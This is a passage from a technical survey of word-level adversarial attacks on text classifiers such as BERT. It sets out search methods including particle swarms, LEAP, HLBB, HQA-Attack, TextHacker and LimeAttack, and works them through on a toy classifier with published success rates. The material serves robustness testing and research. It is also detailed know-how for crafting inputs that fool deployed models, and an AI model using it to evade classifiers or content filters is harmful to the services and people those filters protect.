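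Particle swarm optimisation imitates a flock of birds. Each candidate, or particle, remembers the best position it has reached and also knows the best position anyone in the swarm has reached. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, adapted the method to text, where a position is a whole altered text and its score is again the probability of the wrong label. A particle can't move a small distance from one word towards another, so its velocity at each word governs the probability of changing that word:

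v ← ω·v + (1 − ω)·[I(p, x) + I(g, x)].

Here x is the particle's current word at that place, p is the word in its own best text, and g is the word in the swarm's best text. I equals 1 when the two words being compared match and −1 when they differ. The inertia weight ω sets how much of its old velocity the particle keeps, and falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.2 during the run. The sigmoid function used in the toy classifier turns v into a probability of copying the better word.

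Disagreement with the best texts lowers a word's velocity, which looks backwards at first. If a word matches neither best text, its velocity v drifts towards −2, which gives about a 12% chance of copying in any one move. The swarm therefore adopts good words rather slowly, which probably helps to keep its members different from each other. Separate probabilities determine whether a particle moves at all. Early in the run it tends to move towards its own best text, and later towards the swarm's. After each move it may also receive a random replacement, with probability 1 − 2r, where r is the share of words already altered, so these mutations stop once half the words have changed.

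Zang and colleagues also took their synonyms from a different source, the lexical database HowNet. It labels each sense of a word with sememes, minimal units of meaning drawn from a set of about 2,000. The method treats two words as interchangeable if a sense of one has exactly the same sememes as a sense of the other.

Yoo and colleagues compared the search methods using the same substitutes and constraints. The particle swarm was among the two most successful methods in every case, but the genetic algorithm did poorly for the number of queries it used. A simpler search that keeps the eight best texts in each round used fewer queries than the genetic algorithm in 11 of 15 comparisons, and the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate in only one.

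### LEAP, a swarm for software testing

Xiao and colleagues presented LEAP at ASE 2023, a conference on automated software engineering. They describe the altered texts as test cases and the search as a way to find defects before a deadline, so they give running time as much attention as the success rate. LEAP takes its synonyms from WordNet and keeps the general plan of Zang's swarm, again with 60 particles and 20 rounds, but changes the search in three places.

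The first is the starting population. LEAP finds the best synonym for each word, then picks one word at random, with better-scoring replacements more likely, and makes that single change. Each particle also needs an initial velocity, which LEAP draws partly from a Levy flight, a random walk of many short steps and a few very long ones. The step length is

s = μ / |ν|^(1/β), with β = 1.5,

where μ and ν are normally distributed random numbers. When ν happens to fall close to zero, s becomes very large. Over 500 steps in Xiao and colleagues' illustration, the Levy steps ranged from about −40 to 40, while ordinary random steps stayed between −1 and 1. LEAP draws one value of each kind and uses the larger. The aim is to scatter the particles more widely, so that they don't all gather around the same mediocre text.

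The second change is to the inertia weight, which in Zang's version falls on the same fixed schedule for every particle. LEAP sets each particle's weight according to its score. A particle with a below-average score gets a weight that starts at 0.2 and rises with its score, so the weakest particles keep little of their old velocity and respond most to the best texts found so far. The others get a random weight from a Levy flight and continue to explore.

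The third change is greedy mutation. With probability 1 − r, LEAP tries replacing the words of a particle one at a time and keeps the replacement that improves the score most. Mutation therefore becomes less likely as more of the text is altered.

Xiao and colleagues tested LEAP on three models (BERT, its compressed version DistilBERT, and an older recurrent network) with film reviews, news items and lines of poetry. Its success rate averaged 79.1% over the nine combinations of model and text type, 6.1 percentage points above the next best method, Zang's swarm, at 73.0%. The lead was 0.9 points on film reviews with BERT and 20.4 points on news items with the recurrent network. Without that last combination, the average lead would be 4.3 points.

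The time savings are larger. LEAP took between 2.14 and 147.57 seconds less per successful test case than the other population methods on the two datasets of longer texts. For BERT on news items, Xiao and colleagues also added the components one at a time:

| Version | Success rate | Seconds per success |
|---|---|---|
| Zang's swarm | 69.6% | 177.8 |
| With Levy-flight start | 71.2% | 123.0 |
| With adaptive inertia as well | 77.8% | 99.7 |
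| With greedy mutation as well (LEAP) | 81.2% | 70.2 |

On single lines of poetry, the full set of changes only cut the time from 1.46 to 1.43 seconds. Xiao and colleagues also write that greedy mutation lowered the success rate on these lines by 0.3 points, which they attribute to local optima, but the rates they report rise from 71.1% to 71.4%.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the search itself. The baseline, Zang's method, takes its substitutes from HowNet, while LEAP uses WordNet, so the first step in the table may reflect the change of synonyms as well as the Levy flight. Xiao and colleagues argue that HowNet offers too few substitutes, but Yoo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their tests, the thorough greedy search succeeded on 93.2% of Yelp reviews with HowNet and 63.2% with WordNet, although the sentence-similarity constraints also differed. If WordNet's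 lists are shorter, a swarm that uses them has fewer texts to try per round, which would explain some of the time saved.

TextFooler and PWWS are also missing from the comparison. Xiao and colleagues describe white-box and greedy methods as weak, with success rates of 0.4% to 15.2% on news items, but the black-box ones they ran were CheckList and a typo generator. The white-box baseline reached only 9.6% against BERT despite having access to gradients, so its restrictions on acceptable changes probably limited it more than any lack of information. Jin and colleagues' figures for TextFooler on the same news collection imply a success rate of 86.7% against BERT. That isn't directly comparable with LEAP's 81.2%, because the constraints were different, but it makes it hard to accept a general claim that greedy search is weak.

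Developers can also add the failures to the training data. When Xiao and colleagues retrained BERT this way on film reviews, LEAP's success rate fell from 92.2% to 80.4%. Alzantot and colleagues had found no benefit from adding 1,000 such texts to the training set of the older type of model they used.

### Where the guidance fails

Greedy search fails when the best first change isn't part of the best pair of changes. This can't happen in the toy classifier, where every word adds its weight regardless of the others, but it can after a small modification. Suppose that "cunning" is no longer available, and that the classifier subtracts 3 from s whenever "touching" and "picture" appear together. The greedy search still starts by replacing "moving" with "stirring", which gives 0.668. It then replaces "film" with "picture", which gives 0.622, and has no changes left to try. The text "a clever and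 touching picture" would have scored 0.154 and flipped the label. The search rejected "touching" because "stirring" lowered the score more at that point, and it never returns to a word it has already changed.

Optimisation researchers call such a dead end a local optimum. The thorough greedy search and PWWS would get stuck there too. The genetic algorithm would probably escape, because some of its 60 candidates would have replaced "film" first. When it later replaced "moving" in one of those candidates, "touching" would be the best choice.

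The gap can be large in real tests. On short film reviews with HowNet substitutes, Yoo and colleagues' deletion-ranked search succeeded against BERT on 53.6% of the texts, and the particle swarm succeeded on 82.4%. The ranked search therefore missed an existing failure for at least 28.8% of the texts. The thorough greedy search reached 78.6%, so most of the loss came from fixing in advance the order in which words are replaced, and relatively little came from keeping only one text at a time.

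Population methods search more widely than ranked greedy search but need far more queries. On Yelp reviews, again with HowNet, the swarm averaged 62,346 queries per success, compared with 364 for deletion ranking, and its success rate was 4.7 percentage points higher. With WordNet substitutes, its success rate was 20.6 points higher, and it used about 120 times as many queries. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranked greedy search for long texts or limited time, and the slower methods otherwise. The population methods also did badly under small query budgets because they use hundreds of queries before their candidates improve much.

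When constraints are strict, the choice of search method can make little difference to the success rate. In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) examined a set-up that accepts only synonyms with an embedding similarity of at least 0.9. Words in the vocabulary then have an average of 0.72 substitutes, and further checks remove some of those. A method that picked substitutes at random, and used the confidence score only to decide whether to keep each one, succeeded on 17.3% of short film reviews with about 15 queries each. The thorough greedy search succeeded on 20.6% with 35 queries, and the particle swarm on 22.0% with 2,456.

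When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, the random method succeeded on 98.7% of the reviews with 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words. The thorough greedy search flipped every label and changed 9.2% of the words, using 1,112 queries. With so many substitutes available, almost any search could flip the model's label, and the careful use of scores mainly kept the altered text close to the original.

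## Searching with predicted labels alone

In a label-only search, the tester usually starts by replacing many words at random until the model gives a wrong label. The tester then undoes or improves the replacements for as long as the label stays wrong, which brings the text back towards the decision boundary. A score-guided search instead approaches the boundary from the original text. TextDecepter and LimeAttack also start from the original text but see only labels, so they need other ways to get useful information from them.

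### Why the search starts from a failure

As the toy classifier showed, replacing one word of the original text usually leaves the label unchanged. Trying larger changes blindly soon requires too many queries, since a twenty-word text with ten substitutes per word has 19,000 possible pairs of replacements.

Labels vary much more around a text that the model already misclassifies. Yu and colleagues built TextHacker on an earlier finding that a few synonym replacements easily turn an adversarial text back into a correctly classified one. A tester can put one original word back and check the label. If the correct label returns, the failure depended on that replacement; otherwise, the tester can drop the replacement.

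Maheshwary and colleagues write the aim of such a search as

maximise S(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where S is the semantic similarity of the two texts according to a sentence encoder. They then fold the condition into the objective:

maximise S(x, x′) + δ(x′), where δ(x′) = 0 if the label has flipped and −∞ if it has not.

The objective is −∞ for every text the model still labels correctly, so it can't be used to tell which of them is closest to being misclassified. It ranks misclassified texts by similarity to the original alone. The tester computes similarity with their own encoder and queries the model only to check that the label is still wrong.

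### Random replacement and restoration

Maheshwary and colleagues' method, HLBB, has three stages. The first two, random replacement and restoration, work like this:

1. Pick 30% of the word positions at random.
2. Replace the words there one at a time with random synonyms, and stop as soon as the label flips. If it never flips, the attack fails.
3. Put each original word back on its own, and note which of these restorations keep the wrong label.
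4. Rank those restorations by how similar they make the text to the original.
5. Apply them one after another in that order, and stop just before the correct label returns.

A word's synonyms are the 50 words nearest to it in an embedding space, excluding any with a different part of speech. If the random start replaced m words, the restoration step needs at most 2m queries.

On the toy classifier, suppose the random start replaces all three available words at once. This run ignores the 30% limit, which would allow only one change in a five-word text. The tester doesn't see the probabilities.

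| Query | Text submitted | P(positive), hidden | Label | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a clever and moving film | 0.900 | positive | the label to change |
| 2 | a **cunning** and **stirring** **picture** | 0.289 | negative | the random start works |
| 3 | a **cunning** and **stirring** film | 0.332 | negative | "film" can go back |
| 4 | a clever and **stirring** **picture** | 0.622 | positive | "clever" can't |
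| 5 | a **cunning** and moving **picture** | 0.646 | positive | "moving" can't |

After five queries, the search ends with "a cunning and stirring film", the same test case that the score-guided search found after seven. Restoring either "clever" or "moving" changed the label, whereas no single change to the original text had.

The start was lucky, however. If the random draw had replaced "moving" with "touching", the text would have been "a cunning and touching picture", which narrowly flips the label at 0.475. Restoring "film" gives 0.525, restoring "moving" gives 0.646, and restoring "clever" gives 0.786, so restoring any of them undoes the flip. Restoration alone would leave three of the five words changed when two are enough. To do better, the search has to exchange one synonym for another.

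### A genetic algorithm that optimises similarity

HLBB makes these exchanges in its third stage, with a genetic algorithm. It ranks candidates by similarity to the original text and discards any that the model labels correctly again. Alzantot and colleagues' algorithm instead ranks candidates by the probability of the wrong label, which isn't available to HLBB.

HLBB's basic operation, mutation, takes one replaced word and restores the original if the label stays wrong. Otherwise it tries every synonym and, among those that keep the label wrong, picks the one that makes the whole text most similar to the original, provided that the similarity doesn't fall. Mutating each changed position in turn produces the first population. Later rounds keep the best candidate and produce children in much the same way as Alzantot's algorithm, except that a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is proportional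 to exp(S). HLBB drops children that are labeled correctly or are less similar to the original than the best candidate, then mutates each remaining child at a random position.

The search uses a population of 30 and runs for at most 100 rounds. Selection favors candidates with higher similarity only slightly, because similarities lie in a narrow range. A candidate with a similarity of 0.89 is only about 9% more likely to become a parent than one with 0.80.

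Mutation could improve the unlucky start by replacing "touching" with "stirring", after which the search could undo the "film" substitution. But HLBB accepts the replacement only if it doesn't reduce the text's similarity to the original. If the encoder places "touching" closer to "moving" than it places "stirring", the search stays at three changed words. It is then trapped in a local optimum, as the greedy search was, but for similarity rather than confidence.

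Maheshwary and colleagues removed the later stages in turn and measured the change rate against BERT:

| Version | Long film reviews (IMDB) | Yelp reviews | Sentence pairs (SNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.6% |
| With restoration | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.0% |
| With genetic algorithm | 4.2% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
| With both | 3.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

For an average film review of 215 words, this reduces the number of changed words from about 43 to about seven. Similarity on the same reviews rose from 0.60 to 0.89. The genetic algorithm alone does better than restoration alone, but each of its mutations first tries the original word, which is a form of restoration. The separate restoration stage mainly saves time, and without it the genetic algorithm was at least five times slower. The gains are smaller on the sentence pairs, where the attacked sentence averages about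 eight words, so a single replacement changes 12.5% of it.

A bad start still worsens the final result. When the researchers drew the random starting replacements from the whole vocabulary instead of from synonyms, the final change rate rose from 3.1% to 3.7% on long film reviews, from 10.7% to 18.0% on short ones and from 6.7% to 15.3% on Yelp reviews.

The genetic algorithm also uses many queries. After restoration, an average IMDB review still has about 13 changed words. One mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and 50 for its synonyms, so the first population alone may need 663. A full round of 30 mutations may need about 1,500 more. Maheshwary and colleagues set no query budget, and HLBB's change rate against BERT was 3.1% on long film reviews and 10.7% on short ones. When Ye and colleagues limited it to 1,000 queries per text, the rates were 5.6% and 14.5%.

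### Repeated restoration in HQA-Attack

HLBB ranks the possible restorations once and stops at the first that brings back the correct label. Liu and colleagues object that each restored word changes the text, and so changes how much restoring the next word would increase its similarity to the original. HQA-Attack recalculates the ranking after each restored word. If the best restoration would bring back the correct label, it tries the next best, and it stops only when no single word can be restored without bringing that label back.

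For example, suppose that a classifier like the toy one gives a text with three changed words a score of −0.9, and that restoring those words would add 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Any one restoration alone would keep the score below zero. HLBB applies the one worth 0.6, which brings the score to −0.3, finds that the one worth 0.5 would take it above zero, and stops with two changed words. HQA-Attack skips that word and restores the third, which brings the score to −0.1 and leaves one changed word.

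The extra checks raise HQA-Attack's worst-case query count for restoring m changed words to m(m + 1)/2. If a random start replaces 31% of a 215-word review, restoring the 67 or so changed words could take about 2,278 queries, more than twice Liu and colleagues' limit of 1,000. In practice, they first run a one-pass restoration, which takes fewer queries and leaves fewer changed words for the repeated version.

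HQA-Attack then looks for better synonyms for the words that have to stay changed. Testing all 50 would be expensive, so for each word it proceeds as follows:

1. Draw five synonyms at random and test each one. The one that keeps the wrong label and makes the text most similar to the original becomes the "transition word".
2. Draw five synonyms of the transition word and compute how much each would raise or lower the similarity. This needs no queries.
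3. Average the directions from the transition word to these five in the embedding space. Each direction's weight is its effect on similarity, so a word that lowers the similarity pushes the average the other way.
4. Among the original word's synonyms, choose the one that lies most nearly in the average direction and keeps the wrong label.

The method then rebuilds the text from the original, inserting the new words one at a time until the label flips. Sometimes the label flips before the last few words are inserted. Step 4 is the weak point, because if the words in the best direction all restore the correct label, the method may still have to test most of the list.

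Liu and colleagues also tested the parts separately, using a convolutional network and 1,000 queries per text. The version without the direction estimate picked a random synonym that kept the wrong label.

| Change rate | Short film reviews | News items | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 39.2% | 43.5% | 31.0% |
| Without repeated restoration | 12.6% | 16.5% | 17.2% |
| Without the direction estimate | 11.7% | 11.3% | 3.9% |
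| Full method | 11.2% | 8.8% | 3.3% |

Repeated restoration matters most on long texts, where leaving it out raised the change rate by 13.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on short reviews. The direction estimate helped noticeably on news items, but only by about half a point on either kind of film review.

*SSPAttack*, an earlier and simpler version by an overlapping team (Liu, Xu and colleagues), also restores original words first. It then tests a few random synonyms to find an "anchor" that keeps the wrong label. It looks for a better word only among synonyms closer to the anchor than to the original word, starting with those most like the original.

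It is hard to tell whether HQA-Attack improved on SSPAttack, because the HQA-Attack paper did not test SSPAttack. Against BERT on long film reviews, the published change rates are 2.5% for SSPAttack and 3.6% for HQA-Attack. But the test conditions evidently differed, since HLBB's change rate was 3.4% in the SSPAttack paper and 5.6% in the HQA-Attack paper.

### What the random start decides

Ye et al. and Liu et al. give every method they compare the same random start. That start determines whether an attack succeeds, and the later search affects only the quality of the result. On short film reviews, for example, BERT's accuracy falls to 1.0% whichever method is used.

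Other researchers set a maximum change rate, so success also depends on the later search. Yu and colleagues accept a test case only if it changes less than 25% of the words, and Zhu and colleagues only if it changes less than 10%. A search that runs out of queries before restoring enough words counts as a failure.

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. HLBB succeeded against BERT on 98.9% of long film reviews in its original paper, but on 77.0% in Yu and colleagues' test, which allowed 2,000 queries and only four synonyms per word.

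### Estimating a direction in embedding space

A population of candidates uses up queries quickly, so TextHoaxer works with a single altered text. It represents each word change as a vector in the embedding space, from the original word to its replacement, and stacks these vectors into a matrix P with one row per word. Unchanged words get a zero vector. TextHoaxer then tries to shorten the vectors and make the whole text more similar to the original while keeping the predicted label wrong.

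To decide how to alter P, Ye and colleagues draw a random matrix U and take a trial step, V = P + βU. They turn V back into words by choosing the synonym nearest to the end of each arrow. Starting again from the original text, they insert these words, longest arrow first, until the label flips. This gives a neighbouring adversarial text v′. Its similarity to the original then determines the update of every arrow:

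pᵢ ← pᵢ + η · [ (S(x, v′) − S(x, x′)) / β · uᵢ − 2λpᵢ ].

P moves in the direction of U if the trial text is more similar to the original than the current text is, and the opposite way if it is less similar. The last term, with λ = 0.1, shrinks every arrow slightly, and a further rule sets the shortest ones to zero so that unimportant words go back to the original.

TextHoaxer estimates the change in similarity here, not the model's hidden score, and uses the label only to tell when the trial text has flipped. A trial step needs about one query for each word inserted before the flip, far fewer queries than a round of HLBB. But TextHoaxer moves all the arrows based on the result of one random step, so it doesn't distinguish an arrow that made the text worse from one that improved it.

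Ye, Chen and colleagues, in *LeapAttack*, raise another objection to random directions. The space between words is empty, and many different directions lead to the same nearest synonym, so the random steps may reach only some of the available words. LeapAttack therefore tries actual synonyms and measures the directions to them. It also tries to recover information about the model's score. It defines a margin

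Q(x′) = (score of the wrong class) − (score of the correct class).

The tester can't see Q, but the label shows whether it is above zero. The method first restores original words to bring the text close to the decision boundary. Then, at each position that is still changed, it tests k random synonyms. A synonym that keeps the wrong label gets μ = +1, and one that brings back the correct label gets μ = −1. If dₗ is the arrow from the current word to synonym l, and μ̄ is the average of the k results, the estimated direction of increasing Q is

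g = 1/(k − 1) · Σ (μₗ − μ̄) · dₗ.

LeapAttack then picks the synonym that lies most nearly in that direction from the current word.

This method works well from the unlucky start on the toy classifier. At the position of "moving", the current word is "touching". If LeapAttack tests "stirring", which keeps the wrong label, and "moving", which doesn't, the average is zero and g is the arrow from "moving" to "stirring". LeapAttack then chooses "stirring" even if the sentence encoder scores "touching" higher, and it can restore "film" in the next round.

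The estimate fails when all k synonyms give the same label, because every μₗ then equals the average, g is zero and the queries provide no information about that position. This is likely far from the boundary, which is why LeapAttack restores words first. It can also happen close to the boundary if the word has little influence on the model. Each round uses k queries for every changed word, in addition to those for restoration.

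Liu and colleagues compared the four methods on BERT with the same random start and 1,000 queries per text:

| Change rate | Short film reviews | News items | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 14.5% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% | 15.8% | 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 14.6% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1% | 11.0% | 3.6% |

LeapAttack's estimate of the hidden margin gave no clear advantage over TextHoaxer's use of similarity. HQA-Attack doesn't estimate the model's score, and it changed the fewest words on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues, who developed HQA-Attack, ran these experiments themselves, but the results fit the ablations, in which restoring original words accounted for most of the improvement. They attribute wasted queries in LeapAttack and TextHoaxer to inaccurate gradient estimates.

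### Learning word weights from label changes

TextHacker uses a record of its earlier queries to estimate which words matter. It first replaces every word with a randomly chosen synonym, repeating until the label flips. It then sets up a table of weights, all initially zero, with one row per word position and one column for each word allowed there, including the original.

In each local search step, the method picks up to five of the changed words and gives each a new synonym or its original word. It then queries the model once. If the label is still wrong, it accepts the new text, and otherwise it keeps the old one. In both cases it updates the table. For a position where word b has taken the place of word a, with a reward r of 0.5, the rule is:

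| Result of the query | Weight of b | Weight of a | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label stays wrong | +r | −2r | −r |
| Correct label returns | −r | +2r | +r |

Because the amounts are unequal, the table can track words and positions at the same time. When the label stays wrong, the weight of b rises because b is compatible with the failure. The position's total falls because the change didn't affect the label, so the position is probably unimportant. When the correct label returns, the weight of a rises by 1.0, and the search becomes more likely to leave a in place.

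The weights then guide the random choices. The method picks a changed position with a probability proportional to 1 − σ(total for the position), and a new word with a probability proportional to σ(weight of the word), where σ is the sigmoid function from the toy classifier. In the toy run, trying "clever" in place of "cunning" brings back the positive label. The weights become −0.5 for "clever" and 1.0 for "cunning", and the position's total becomes 0.5. The value of 1 − σ(total) for that position falls from 0.5, the value for an untested position, to 0.378, which makes the position less likely to be picked. The search therefore uses more of its later queries on words that it may be able to restore.

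TextHacker keeps four texts at a time and mixes pairs of them, again using the weights. It runs eight local search steps on each of the six resulting texts, so a generation uses about 48 queries, compared with up to 1,500 for HLBB. It selects texts for the next generation by the number of changed words and ignores semantic similarity. This would also help with the unlucky start, because the method could accept "stirring" for "touching" regardless of the encoder's similarity score.

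Yu and colleagues tested parts of the method against BERT on long film reviews with a budget of 2,000 queries:

| Version | Success rate | Change rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weight table without the wider search | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| Search without the weight table | 79.6% | 6.2% |
| Local search replaced by HLBB's mutation | 79.1% | 6.1% |
| Full method | 81.5% | 3.4% |

The table adds only 1.9 percentage points to the success rate but nearly halves the change rate. The table is of little use by itself. Yu and colleagues also compared the learned weights for one short review with word importances computed from BERT's confidence scores, and found that the two agreed on the most important words. The ablation is better evidence that the weights contain useful information, because this comparison covers only one review.

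A weakness of the learning rule is that it gives the same reward to every position changed in a step, because each step returns only one label. If a step changes five words and only one essential word brings the correct label back, the four unimportant positions also look important until later steps correct the mistake. Yu and colleagues call the rule coarse-grained, and they use the sigmoid to stop the weights from drifting too far apart.

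TextHacker ignores similarity, and on the same film reviews its test cases had an average similarity of 82.3%, below HLBB at 84.9% and TextHoaxer at 85.8%, although it changed fewer words than either. Yu and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off because the sentence encoder is slow. In their test of 20 reviews on Amazon's sentiment service, TextHacker took 5.7 minutes per attack, compared with 8.7 for HLBB and 9.3 for TextHoaxer.

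### Starting from the original text

A search that starts from the original text doesn't have to make random changes and then undo them, but it needs queries whose labels vary. TextDecepter gets them by splitting the text into sentences. Suppose a review has three sentences that the model classifies as positive on their own and one that it classifies as negative. The negative sentence combined with one positive sentence may still be classified as positive, but probably by a smaller margin than the full review. Saxena calls such a combination an aggregate. Because it is closer to the decision boundary, replacing one word is more likely to change its label.

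The method ranks sentences by how few of them are needed to outweigh the negative ones, then goes through their words by part of speech, with adjectives before adverbs. For each word, it looks for a synonym that flips the label of the whole text, or failing that, of the sentence containing the word, or failing that, of an aggregate. It accumulates replacements in the full text until the label changes. Finally, it restores each original word whose replacement isn't needed for the label change.

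When Saxena accepted a synonym only if it changed the predicted label of the full text, BERT's accuracy under attack was 63.2% on long film reviews and 75% on short ones. When smaller pieces of the text guided the search, accuracy fell to 30.9% and 42.4%. These pieces therefore provide much of the information that a confidence score would have given.

TextDecepter assumes that the evidence in different sentences adds up, so it can fail when one sentence reverses the meaning of the previous one. It also has nothing to combine when a text has only one sentence. Ten positive sentences have 1,023 possible combinations, but the method usually tests fewer because it drops each sentence once it has ranked it. Across the three kinds of classifier, the average number of queries ranged from 123 to 190 on short reviews and from 1,369 to 1,918 on long ones.

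LimeAttack fits a simple model of its own to the labels. It uses LIME, a method published in 2016 for explaining individual predictions of a black-box model. For a text of n words, Zhu and colleagues create n copies with random words masked, and query each one. They then fit a linear model that predicts the label from the words still present:

label ≈ θ₀ + Σ θᵢzᵢ,

where zᵢ is 1 if word i is visible and 0 if it is masked. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit. The coefficient θᵢ serves as the importance of word i. Masking several words at once can change the label even where deleting any one of them can't.

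The toy classifier's label turns negative only when both "clever" and "moving" are masked, which brings the score to zero. If the tester tried all 32 combinations of masks and weighted them equally, both words would get a coefficient of 0.5 and the other three would get zero. The tester would thus learn which words matter, but not that "moving" has a larger weight than "clever".

LimeAttack would use only five masked copies for this text. If each word has an even chance of being masked, the probability that no copy masks both words is (3/4)⁵, or about 24%. All five labels would then be positive, and the fit would provide no information. More copies would reduce this risk, but each one requires another query.

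After ranking the words, LimeAttack replaces them in order of importance and keeps several altered texts at each step. Without scores to show which are closest to flipping, it keeps the three most similar to the original, the three least similar and three at random. The least similar texts are more likely to have moved a long way towards the decision boundary, and the most similar ones make better test cases if they flip.

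Zhu and colleagues tested both ideas on short film reviews against BERT, with 1,000 queries per text. Choosing words at random instead of by importance reduced the success rate from 39.3% to 30.1%. Keeping only the most similar texts reduced it to 35.8%, and keeping only the least similar texts reduced it to 31.5%.

The main comparison used a much tighter limit of 100 queries. Against BERT on short reviews, LimeAttack had a success rate of 29.2%, compared with 27.0% for TextHoaxer and 26.5% for TextHacker. Against a convolutional network, its rate was 49.9%, barely ahead of TextHacker's 49.4%. With 1,000 queries, at least one other method beat LimeAttack on two of the seven combinations of model and dataset.

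The 10% limit on changed words favours a search that starts from the original text. The short reviews average 18 words, so a typical one allows a single replacement. LimeAttack's average change rate of 5.3% against the convolutional network is close to one word in 18. For many of these reviews, then, the test is only whether one replacement can flip the label, and it is sensible to check this by trying replacements directly. The toy text needs two changes and would count as a failure under this limit.

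Longer texts are harder for LimeAttack. Ranking the words takes one query each, and changing one more word may then take 450 queries, because the search may have to test 50 synonyms in each of the nine texts it has kept. In Zhu and colleagues' tests with no query limit, LimeAttack averaged 269 queries per short review and 879 per news item against the convolutional network, although the news items are only about 43 words long. Fitting a more elaborate model to the labels made almost no difference with 100 queries, but with 2,000, a decision tree raised the success rate on short reviews from 59.4% to 61.6%.

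## How the two settings compare in success, cost and validity

In several published comparisons, methods that use only labels find more failures than methods that also use confidence scores. Their advantage must come from something other than the lack of scores, such as a better search, a wider choice of replacement words or more queries, because a tester who has scores can always ignore them and run a hard-label method. When researchers kept most of these factors the same, using scores usually led to a much higher success rate or far fewer queries.

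A high success rate means little if the edits change the correct label. Human readers gave between 77% and 96% of the altered texts their original label, depending on the study. Readers also disagree with some labels of unaltered texts, so the edits did not cause all of the disagreement.

### HLBB against TextFooler

On AG News, a collection of short news items, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 94.2% to 12.5% and changed 22.0% of the words. HLBB, the genetic search from 2020, reduced it to 5.8% and changed 12.2%, without seeing a single score. Maheshwary and colleagues compared the two methods on 24 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy after the attack was lower with HLBB in 18 of them, lower with TextFooler in four, and equal in two. (They also write that HLBB cuts the remaining accuracy by at least 32% "across all datasets and target models", which the last six cases contradict.)

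The comparison used different rules for the two methods, though. The TextFooler figures for BERT on short film reviews match Jin and colleagues' published figures, so Maheshwary and colleagues probably reused them. TextFooler also sets minimum similarities for synonyms and sentences. HLBB searches for similar texts without requiring a minimum similarity, so it has more candidates to choose from. Maheshwary and colleagues also discarded test cases that changed more than 25% of the words, which lowers HLBB's average change rate.

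They give no query counts either. HLBB may mutate each changed position up to 25 times, using up to 51 queries each time. About five words stay changed in an average AG News item, so the search could use more than 6,000 queries on those five words. TextFooler usually uses five to eight queries per word, so it would need roughly 200 to 350 for the whole 43-word item.

HLBB's advantage probably comes partly from its longer search. When Liu and colleagues limited it to 1,000 queries, it changed 17.8% of the words in these news items, closer to TextFooler's 22.0% than to the 12.2% reported earlier for HLBB. Some of that increase may come from a difference in counting, because they seem to have kept the heavily altered texts in their average.

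Other comparisons in the HLBB paper also involve attacks that take their synonyms from different sources. Against a convolutional network on news items, HLBB succeeded on 99.0% of texts and PWWS on 43.3%, but PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet. On sentence pairs, HLBB succeeded against BERT more often than the particle swarm did (94.8% versus 78.9%), but it changed 16.7% of the words and the swarm changed 11.7%.

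### The same number of queries

Yu and colleagues removed one of these differences by giving every method 2,000 queries per text. Against BERT on news items, TextHacker succeeded on 63.2% of the texts, Zang's particle swarm on 45.8% and Alzantot's genetic algorithm on 40.5%, although only the last two used the model's scores. TextHacker beat the genetic algorithm in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the swarm in 12. The swarm did slightly better against BERT on short film reviews, with 74.4% to TextHacker's 73.1%.

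Yu and colleagues also tested textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 500 queries per text. The swarm beat TextHacker on all three entailment datasets, by 0.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The attacked sentences have only about ten words, so the swarm can probably complete more useful rounds before it runs out of queries.

Yu and colleagues compared against only two score-based methods, both population-based, which do badly on small query budgets. They did not include TextFooler or PWWS. Their main results show that a good hard-label search can beat an inefficient score-based one, but they don't measure how much access to scores helps an attack.

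An experiment in their appendix makes this clearer. On long film reviews, again with BERT and 2,000 queries, they varied only the number of texts that each method keeps at once:

| Method | Success with 30 texts | Change rate | Success with 4 texts | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (scores) | 35.5% | 3.4% | 88.2% | 9.4% |
| Particle swarm (scores) | 47.3% | 2.8% | 75.6% | 6.4% |
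| HLBB (labels) | 77.0% | 4.8% | 65.3% | 4.5% |
| TextHacker (labels) | 80.6% | 4.7% | 81.5% | 3.4% |

With a population of 30 texts, the score-based genetic algorithm uses up its budget in a few rounds. With four, its success rate rises by 52.7 points and passes TextHacker's, but it changes almost three times as many words. In Yu and colleagues' main results, its success rate on the same reviews is 50.9%, with a 5.0% change rate. They write that they adjusted the population sizes to improve the score-based methods, and they evidently took the change rate into account. A tester who cared only about finding failures would have chosen four texts and ranked the genetic algorithm above TextHacker.

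### Similar rules with and without scores

Zhu and colleagues compared LimeAttack with TextFooler under more similar conditions. Both methods start from the original text, rank its words and replace the most important ones first. Both had the same 50 synonyms per word and could change at most 10% of the text, with no limit on queries.

| Model and texts | TextFooler success | Queries | LimeAttack success | Queries |
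|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, short film reviews | 46.5% | 51 | 47.6% | 821 |
| Convolutional, short film reviews | 60.9% | 52 | 62.5% | 269 |
| Recurrent, short film reviews | 65.8% | 50 | 61.2% | 253 |
| Convolutional, news items | 32.1% | 44 | 38.1% | 879 |
| Recurrent, news items | 30.5% | 47 | 35.4% | 975 |
| Convolutional, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 51.0% | 52 | 51.0% | 150 |
| Recurrent, film-review sentences (SST-2) | 52.1% | 51 | 50.5% | 320 |

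The success rates are similar, but LimeAttack needed about 3 to 21 times as many queries as TextFooler. Some of the extra queries, and some of LimeAttack's successes, come from its wider search, which keeps nine altered texts at each step where TextFooler keeps one. The remaining extra queries are needed because LimeAttack works without scores.

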